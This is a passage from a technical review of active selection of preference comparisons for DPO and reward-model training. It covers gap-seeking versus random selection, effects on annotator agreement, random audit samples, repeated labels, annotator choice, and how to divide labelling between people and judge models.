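With DPO, the two gap-seeking rules gained well over twice as much as random choice, and the three bandit rules gained half as much or less. More than half of the gap-seeking rules' gains came from AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS gained 0.083 and random choice 0.036, so the advantage was smaller but still clear. DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to do better than random choice did with 60,000.

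Random selection does much better at training reward models. It beats two of the bandit rules, and although it scores below the gap-seeking rules, the difference may not be real. When the researchers repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single random run. Tuning may partly explain the higher figures in the table, because the researchers chose the active rules' settings by their scores on that benchmark, and random selection has no such settings. In DPO, the two rules kept most of their advantage when repeated, with average gains of 0.114 and 0.101.

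### Why clear contrasts can teach more than near-ties

These results seem to conflict with information theory. In the example, the estimated gap between A and D is 5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 99% of people would prefer A. A label on that pair provides at most 0.06 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for a near-tie. By that measure, DRTS usually selects one of the least informative pairs to label.

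But information gain measures what the label would add to the reward model, and here the developer is training a chatbot. DPO starts with an implied reward gap of zero for every pair, equivalent to predicting a 50:50 split. The chatbot can therefore learn a lot from A and D, even though the reward model can't. If 99% of people prefer A, the average push towards A is proportional to 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. On a pair that splits people 55:45, it is proportional to 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, because most of the labels cancel out.

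*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which inspired the gap-seeking rules, proposes that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either one is. In one test, its researchers trained Tülu 3 on pairs whose preferred response came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The resulting model scored an average of 0.4 points higher than one trained on Tülu 3's official preference data, which had much better preferred responses. In another version, the preferred responses came from a small Llama model that is worse than Tülu 3 at school mathematics, yet Tülu 3's mathematics score rose by 5.5 points.

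A theorem by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt whose responses are all about equally good can't change the model much. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts produce large or useful updates. In their experiments, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts gave length-adjusted win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. Every group's model was already trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which may be why the choice of prompts added so little.

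They also report that the top tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts gave a 37.0% win rate, against 36.4% for the whole dataset. There was no random tenth for comparison, so this may only show that the dataset is larger than it needs to be.

This explanation is awkward for active learning, because a developer hardly needs to buy a label that a reward model can already predict with 99% confidence. The fixed Qwen pair in the table had the highest DPO gain and used no labels. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used this kind of pairing.

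The gap-seeking rules also benefited from an ensemble built on Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score responses. A larger model from the same series scores 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge that supplied the labels. Much of the information about which responses were good may therefore have come from labels others had collected. The judge still contributed something, because using the larger Skywork model's scores as labels made the trained chatbots worse in early experiments. A developer working in a new language or a specialist field might have no comparable model to start from.

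### Testing the explanation

In the table, the size of the gap predicts the DPO gain up to a point. The five methods with gaps below 1 all gained less than 0.05, and the four with gaps above 1.6 all gained more than 0.11, but among those four, larger gaps did not bring larger gains. Guo and colleagues likewise found that selecting prompts by preference variance gave win rates 1 to 2 points higher than selecting those with the largest reward gap. The quality of the preferred response is a poor alternative explanation for the gains, because double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB chose better preferred responses than either gap-seeking rule and gained far less.

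Removing the weak models from the pool provides a second test.

| Models that wrote the responses | Mean gain with DRTS and DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

The benefit nearly vanished with only the largest models. This fits the explanation well, because a rule can't find large gaps among responses that are all good. The table has no random baseline for the smaller pools, so it can't show whether DRTS still had any advantage there.

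The third test was to replace DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO.

| How the pair is chosen | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |

With IPO and SimPO, random selection nearly catches up with the active selection rules. In separate tests, the standard deviation between runs was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so only the advantage of DRTS with IPO clearly exceeds the noise. Random pairs with SimPO even scored higher than any of the methods did with DPO, although DRTS with DPO scores higher if AlpacaEval 2 is left out. Much of the apparent benefit of gap-seeking is therefore specific to DPO. The rules still saved labels with IPO and SimPO, because random selection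 needed a large dataset to come close.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Gleave and Irving | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Stored human choices | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Qwen 3 235B |
| Responses | Stored summaries | Written by the chatbot in training | Written by 30 other models |
| Random baseline | Random stored comparisons | Random pairs of the chatbot's responses | Random pairs from the 30 responses |
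| What is trained | A reward model | A chatbot | A chatbot and a reward model |
| How it is scored | Predicting human choices | Win rate, usual benchmarks | Four benchmarks, RewardBench 2 |
| Active selection against random | No significant difference | No consistent gain | Large gain for gap-seeking with DPO |

Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, so their result needs a different explanation from Gleave and Irving's. They suggest that random choice did well because pretraining had already taught the models most of what they needed, and because any pair of fresh responses is informative enough. Strong pretraining can't be the whole reason, since Tülu 3 also had it and the choice of pairs still mattered a great deal. The source of the responses is a more plausible explanation. One chatbot's responses to a prompt are probably closer in quality than those of 30 models ranging from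 tiny to huge. The rewards implied by a chatbot still in training are probably also a worse guide to quality than a finished reward model.

Active selection can help even when all the responses come from a single chatbot, as it did in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. They used essentially the infomax rule, which did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. There, infomax favoured small, old models because their erratic quality made them hard to predict. As a result, even the preferred responses scored only 3.67 on average, against 4.52 with random selection. Infomax has no weaker models to favour when one improving chatbot writes every response.

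Papers sometimes use the same name for different selection rules. *CoAct* (2026) compares its method with a "preference certainty" rule that it credits to Muldrew and colleagues, but its version picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, while Muldrew and colleagues picked those with the highest. A poor result for the low-certainty version would therefore not be evidence against the original.

Active selection is easier when the aim is to find the best of a few options. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) studied how to find which model answers each kind of prompt best. Their rule compares pairs of models more often when the result is more uncertain. In simulations with up to five options and 1,000 comparisons, it led to better recommendations than uniform sampling, especially with an estimator designed for the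 purpose. Older rules, including double Thompson sampling, sometimes did worse than uniform sampling even in this easier setting.

### The computing cost of selection

Oh and colleagues' rule made each cycle of selection and training take 181 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 9. They consider this twentyfold increase hard to justify, but it adds little to the cost of human labels. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs 19 cents per cycle, which normally covers a whole batch, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows $2 to $5 for a single comparison with three annotators. The extra time matters more when a judge model supplies the labels for a tenth of the price, and most when it keeps annotators waiting.

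Gap-seeking has a different drawback, because the developer has to generate many responses and discard most of them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them all took another 600, and selection took only 32. Using DRTS on 10,000 prompts and scoring only the selected pairs would take roughly 110 GPU-hours. Random selection on 60,000 prompts would take about 80, because it requires only two responses per prompt.

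Gap-seeking therefore needs fewer labels when a judge model provides them, but it doesn't save computing. If people labelled the comparisons instead, at $2 each, no judge model would have to score the responses. Gap-seeking would then save $100,000 in labelling but use about 65 extra GPU-hours, provided that the results held with human labels.

### Human labels and judge labels

Neither of the large 2026 studies used human labels. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels in their 10% experiment as human, but a language model produced them. Of the studies that did use human labels, Melo and colleagues found gains from active selection, as did Zhao and Jun, but Gleave and Irving did not.

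Results with artificial labels may not carry over to human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a robotics study, first tested its method on simulated control tasks, with artificial labels that always favoured the behaviour with the higher reward. Its active version matched or beat the other algorithms on most of the 12 tasks but did badly on two. With crowdworkers' labels, none of the algorithms learned to predict the choices well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. Disagreement among the crowdworkers is one possible reason, since the researchers had designed their method for a single annotator.

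Judge models bring a different risk. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that active selection can expose biases that cancel out in a representative sample. Suppose a judge overrates bulleted lists in answers about coding and underrates them by the same amount in answers about cooking. A reward model that gives lists a single value across all topics would learn roughly the right value from equal numbers of coding and cooking prompts, but it would overvalue lists if the selection rule picked mostly coding prompts. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with people on only 62.7% of the comparisons in one check, so it could have had large biases of this kind.

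The human labels in all these tests came from stored datasets, so the tests can't show how annotators would behave if they saw only the comparisons that a rule selects. Annotators might get tired or careless after many near-ties, or start to skim after many obvious winners. In their robotics study, Bıyık and colleagues asked live participants selected questions, but they compared two active rules with each other and not with random selection.

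## How selection changes agreement, and how to spend a labelling budget

When a rule selects the comparisons that annotators see, their agreement rate changes even if they work as before. Suppose half the comparisons in a pool are close, with 55% of people preferring the same response, and half are clear, with 90% preferring the same response. Two annotators will agree on about 51% of the close comparisons and 82% of the clear ones, so their overall rate depends on the proportion of each they see.

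| Comparisons sent to annotators | Observed agreement | Kappa, with balanced sides |
|---|---|---|
| Random: half close, half clear | 66% | 0.33 |
| 90% close | 54% | 0.07 |
| 90% clear | 79% | 0.58 |

The annotators are the same in every row, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement ranges from "slight" to "moderate".

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted reward gaps, which would lower measured agreement, whereas rules that favour large gaps would raise it.

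Agreement also depends on how a developer generates the responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works out a special case in which both responses are random draws from one language model, and annotators pick the better one only 67.5% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on between 56% and 67.5% of comparisons, depending on how much the comparisons vary in difficulty.

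Developers also often generate $N$ responses and pair the best with the worst or with a random one. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses typically differ by 1.1, and annotators would agree about 63% of the time. The best and worst of eight typically differ by 2.8, which raises agreement to about 90%. However, comparisons between middling responses become rare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck.

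### Keeping a random audit sample

A developer who judges annotators by their agreement on selected comparisons can easily misjudge them. Suppose one vendor's annotators receive the batch that is 90% close and agree on 52% of the close comparisons and 85% of the clear ones. Another vendor's annotators receive the batch that is 90% clear and agree on 50% of the close comparisons and 78% of the clear ones. The first vendor has higher agreement on both kinds, but its overall agreement is 55%, against 75% for the second. Agreement can also fall from round to round because the selection rule finds more near-ties, even if no annotator has become tired or careless.

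Close comparisons make careless annotators harder to spot. Someone who clicks at random agrees with a careful annotator half the time, and two careful annotators agree only slightly more often than that on close comparisons. A developer who wants an 80% chance of telling a careful annotator from a random one, using a standard test at the 5% significance level, needs about 20 shared comparisons if 90% of them are clear, 70 if they are a random sample, and 1,500 if 90% are close.

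The remedy is a random audit sample. Before applying the selection rule, the developer draws comparisons at random from the whole pool, mixes them unmarked into the normal work, and gives each to at least two randomly assigned people. At 66% agreement, about 340 comparisons with two labels each give a margin of error of five percentage points. These 680 labels are about 7% of a 10,000-label project. If the chatbot changes during the project, it helps to keep some of the original audit comparisons and add new ones. A change in agreement on the original comparisons suggests that the annotators have changed, and the new ones show how often people agree on the latest responses.

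An audit of this size can measure the annotator pool as a whole but not individual annotators, because MultiPref's labels came from 227 people and 680 labels would average about three per person. *ResponseRank* deals with a similar problem when it trains on only part of MultiPref, since picking comparisons one by one could leave some annotators with a single label. It adds each annotator's labels as a group until it has enough data. A developer could concentrate each round's audit on a few annotators and choose different ones the next round.

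Weighting is a partial substitute for an audit. If a developer knows each comparison's chance of selection, weighting the comparisons by the inverse of that chance recovers the agreement rate for the whole pool. In the batch where 90% of comparisons are close, each clear comparison would count nine times as much as a close one, and the weighted rate would be 66% again, but it would depend heavily on a few clear comparisons. Most selection rules take only the highest-scoring comparisons, so the rest of the pool has no chance of selection and weighting cannot represent it.

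Reporting agreement separately for small and large reward gaps makes batches easier to compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement should be about 51% at a gap of 0.2 and 82% at a gap of 2.2, so a rate of 51% at the small gap is no cause for concern. If agreement at the large gap is only 60%, either the annotators are careless or want different things, or the reward model is wrong, so those comparisons are worth reading.

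The gaps should come from a model that did not train on the labels in question. They also depend on how the developer built the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues derive what a reward model learns when the preferred response is the best of $N$ and the rejected one is a separate random draw. If there are many possible responses and two of them are better than shares $F_1$ and $F_2$ of the rest, the learned gap is approximately

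$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.6 when $N$ is 2 and 4.1 when $N$ is 8. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these gaps into preference probabilities of 64% and 98%, even though the responses and people's tastes are the same in both cases. A developer can use the audit sample to check the actual agreement at a given gap.

### New comparisons or repeated labels

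A developer with a budget of 3,000 labels can label 3,000 comparisons once or 1,000 comparisons three times. A majority vote of three labels cuts a 16% error rate to 7%, but the model trains on a third as many comparisons.

A theorem in *CoAct* implies that $n$ labels with a random error rate of $\epsilon$ are worth roughly $n(1-2\epsilon)^2$ correct ones. The table applies this to both options. The last column shows how many times the cost of one label a comparison must cost to prepare before buying three labels for each comparison is the better option.

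| Accuracy of one label | Value of 3,000 single labels | Value of 1,000 majority votes | Preparation cost at which three labels pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 88 | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 480 | 323 | 1.0 labels |
| 84% | 1,387 | 744 | 2.3 labels |

By this measure, single labels always win when preparing a comparison costs nothing.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that repeated labels can be better even then. They randomly flipped some of the labels in 12 standard classification datasets and trained decision trees on the results. On a mushroom dataset with labels that were right 60% of the time, adding labels to the same 100 examples gave a more accurate model than labelling new examples. With labels that were right 80% of the time and 50 examples to start from, new examples were better. The exchange rate assumes that random errors average out, but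 a decision tree can memorise them. Reward models also tend to memorise errors, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), so the advantage of single labels may be smaller in practice than in the table.

Sheng and colleagues also tested a case where preparing an example cost three times as much as labelling it. Collecting five labels instead of one then only doubled the cost of an example, from four units to eight. With labellers who were 60% accurate, majority voting beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. Preference data rarely has this cost structure, because responses are cheap to generate and every additional annotator has to read the whole comparison. The result could apply to research reports or long agent tasks, where producing two candidates may cost more than judging them.

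The 2008 experiments assumed that an annotator is equally accurate on every item. In preference data, accuracy depends on the comparison, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* attributes more of the noise to complex or ambiguous prompts. (It estimates that 39% of the samples in Anthropic's public data are noisy, compared with the 25% of labels that Wang and colleagues' reward models contradicted.) Collecting three labels instead of one raises the chance of recording the response most people prefer from 55% to 57% on a close comparison and from 90% to 97% on a clear one. The largest gain is about ten points, when 79% of people agree. Repeating labels therefore helps little on the near-ties that uncertainty sampling favours.

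A developer can also repeat labels only where they are needed. Sheng and colleagues found that adding labels wherever the votes are most evenly split eventually does worse than giving every item the same number, because the extra labels keep going to the same few items. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other almost certainly has the correct majority, but its votes will always look split. Meanwhile, an item with three identical wrong votes never gets another label.

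Their better rule estimates the chance that the current majority is wrong. If we assume at the start that every vote share is equally plausible, that chance is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after 3–0 and practically zero after 600–400. They combined this with the uncertainty of a model trained on the labels, so an item got more labels only if both its votes and the model were uncertain. The table shows average accuracy across the 12 datasets when individual labels were right 60% of the time.

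| How the extra labels were allocated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 73.7% |
| By doubt about the vote | 76.4% |
| By the model's uncertainty | 78.8% |
| By both | 79.5% |

Even this rule needs a limit for preferences. If 52% of people prefer one response, the majority will still be in doubt after 100 labels, and it hardly matters which response wins. A developer could stop at five labels and record the split. Recording splits is one of the main reasons to repeat labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues recorded no overall preference for 22% of the comparisons, all of which would have had a winner if each had been labelled only once.

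Stopping early on easy items saves money. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), simulated annotators labelled each image until the estimated confidence in its label passed a threshold. The same budget then covered about 23% more images in one setting and 50% more in another.

The best plan also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared weak labels at 10 cents with good ones at $1 on five classification tasks. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best, because the budget would cover too few good ones. A mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. Similarly, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that one method of choosing pairs worked best on a tight budget and another when labels were almost unlimited.

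When training runs in several rounds, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* recommends spending more of the budget in the early rounds. The study used simulated labels and assumed that every pair costs the same to label. But people may take longer over close comparisons, which would make the pairs it recommends labelling cost more than average.

### Choosing the annotator as well

One good annotator can be more accurate than the majority vote of several. By Sheng and colleagues' formula, if three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best of them. If their accuracies are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right 78.5% of the time, more often than the best of them. A developer who knows how reliable each annotator is can therefore improve accuracy by choosing who labels what.

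Liu and colleagues describe this in their survey as a joint design problem, in which the developer scores every possible pairing of a comparison and an annotator. Each annotator has a reliability, $\beta$, that multiplies the reward gap:

$$p = \sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$$

An annotator with a $\beta$ of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the response with the higher reward. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lets $\beta$ vary by topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and jazz recommendations poorly. The Fisher information from one label becomes

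$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

where $z$ is again the difference between the two responses' features. For each label, the algorithm uses D-optimality to choose the comparison and the annotator together.

The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, as the same paper proves. The table shows $\beta^2p(1-p)$ for three annotators.

| Reliability | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 2 |
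|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| $\beta$ = 2 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

At a gap of 2, the annotator with a $\beta$ of 2 picks the better response 98% of the time, and their choices would look much the same at a gap of 3. The annotator with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and the frequency of their mistakes helps show how large the gap is. The less reliable annotator is useful in this way only if the developer knows each person's reliability and wants to measure the gap. The more reliable annotator is always the one to use for finding out which response is better.

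The researchers infer that a developer should not rely only on lawyers for questions about law, because people from other fields can add valuable insights. The theorem doesn't support that reason. It assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and that non-lawyers differ only in following them less reliably, so it doesn't account for different points of view.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 20 annotators, 10,000 comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels, and then on PRISM with 14 groups of annotators, 22 topics and 5,000 labels. On PRISM, the trained reward model picked one of two to four responses to each question, and the researchers averaged the scores people had given those picks.

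| What the algorithm chose | Error in the estimated reward, simulation | Score of chosen responses, batches of 50 | Score of chosen responses, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing comparisons accounted for most of the gain. On PRISM, choosing only the comparisons did worse than random selection, and choosing both beat random selection by only 0.5 to 1 point out of 100. The full method had a clearer advantage on some other tests. For example, on the easy AlpacaEval comparisons in RewardBench, its reward model was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for random selection.

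PRISM is also an awkward dataset for this purpose. Participants scored responses in their own conversations, so the data can't show how someone else would have judged the same pair. The researchers had to estimate the reliability of every group on every topic before selection could begin, and a new project would have to buy labels to make those estimates.

Choosing annotators changes whose preferences the reward model learns. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be the average person's reward, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust combination. Favouring annotators whose choices fit the current reward estimate would settle that question by default, because people with firm minority tastes make choices that fit it badly and would be selected less often. It would probably also raise measured agreement, so the audit sample needs randomly chosen annotators as well as randomly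 chosen comparisons.

### Dividing the work between people and judge models

Judge models let a project buy human labels only where they are worth the extra cost. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MultiPref, presents a routing method for finding those cases. The method trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and machine labels, then searches for the mixture with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

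*CoAct*, from 2026, decides from the chatbot's own answers. It works as follows on problems with a definite answer.

1. The chatbot writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
2. If too few solutions share the most common answer, the problem is a candidate for checking by a trusted source, called the oracle. The problems with the least consistent answers go first. A threshold of four or five solutions out of eight worked best.
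3. The oracle also checks some problems with consistent answers, because a chatbot can make the same mistake every time. The algorithm picks those that look least like problems the oracle has already confirmed as correct.
4. The chatbot trains on the oracle's labels and on its own labels for the remaining consistent problems. It also writes new problems modelled on the confirmed ones, and keeps those it answers consistently.

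Each round used 300 oracle labels. The table shows how many test problems Llama-3-8B solved after four rounds. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and WebInstruct contains physics problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Oracle labels, random choice | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Oracle labels, *CoAct*'s choice | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
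| The same, with the chatbot's own labels | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Full method, with new problems | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

On GSM8K, better selection added about two points, and the chatbot's own labels and new problems added seven. On MATH, selection added nothing. The main lesson is that the unlabelled data was useful, though most active learning methods ignore it.

The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and no people took part, so the results show what happens when a reliable checker is available. Step 1 also needs a final answer to count, which a story or a piece of advice doesn't have. *CoAct*'s theorem supports mixing the labels. With 300 correct labels and 3,000 machine labels of which 20% are wrong, it predicts that the shortfall from the best possible chatbot will be at most about half as large as with the correct labels alone. But the theorem assumes that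 the machine's mistakes are random, and if they all reflect the same misconception, the chatbot may learn it.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and their work guided software that curated tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked over about nine months and spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

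### What agreement with a judge model can show

Developers usually decide whether to trust a judge model by how often it agrees with people, and selection distorts that rate as well. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reran classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control. Thirteen language models and three PhD students labelled 100 texts from each study. The researchers compared the models with one student at a time and called a text ambiguous if the other two students disagreed about it.

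| | Clear texts | Ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Studies where people agreed more | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Studies where people agreed less | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These figures are the shares of texts on which an average model matched the remaining student. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, the third person's label decides the majority, so the models matched the majority on about two in three ambiguous texts. If preference data followed the first row, a judge model would match people 87% of the time in a batch that was 90% clear and 68% of the time in one that was 90% ambiguous. The exact figures may differ for chatbot responses, since these texts were political, but a developer should still test a judge model on the kind of comparisons it will label.

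The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. In the more reliable studies, two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when they split. Disagreement among judge models is therefore a cheap way to find comparisons that people should label. Clearer instructions can then resolve some of the disagreement. For one task, they raised Krippendorff's alpha among the students from 0.27 to 0.64.

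If people review only the comparisons on which judge models disagree, they will miss every mistake that the models share. Nakamura and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random subset, which they use to correct the models' estimate of how many texts are ambiguous. For example, suppose judge models disagree on 30% of all comparisons and on 28% of a random subset, but people find 38% of that subset ambiguous. The models' estimate is ten points too low in the subset, so the corrected estimate for all comparisons is 40%.

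High agreement between a judge model and people doesn't show that either is right, because they can share a bias, as annotators can. If each independently picks the longer response 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90% of comparisons. But if the longer response is better in 60% of comparisons, each will be right 59% of the time. Shared biases are likely because developers train many judge models on human labels.

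Disagreement between a judge model and a person is just as hard to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. They conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence. That is reasonable when everyone is applying the same written definition, or when the comparison depends on a fact that the developer can verify by checking a source or running the code. But when the label is meant to record what a person likes, the developer is measuring that person's considered choice, which a judge model can only predict.
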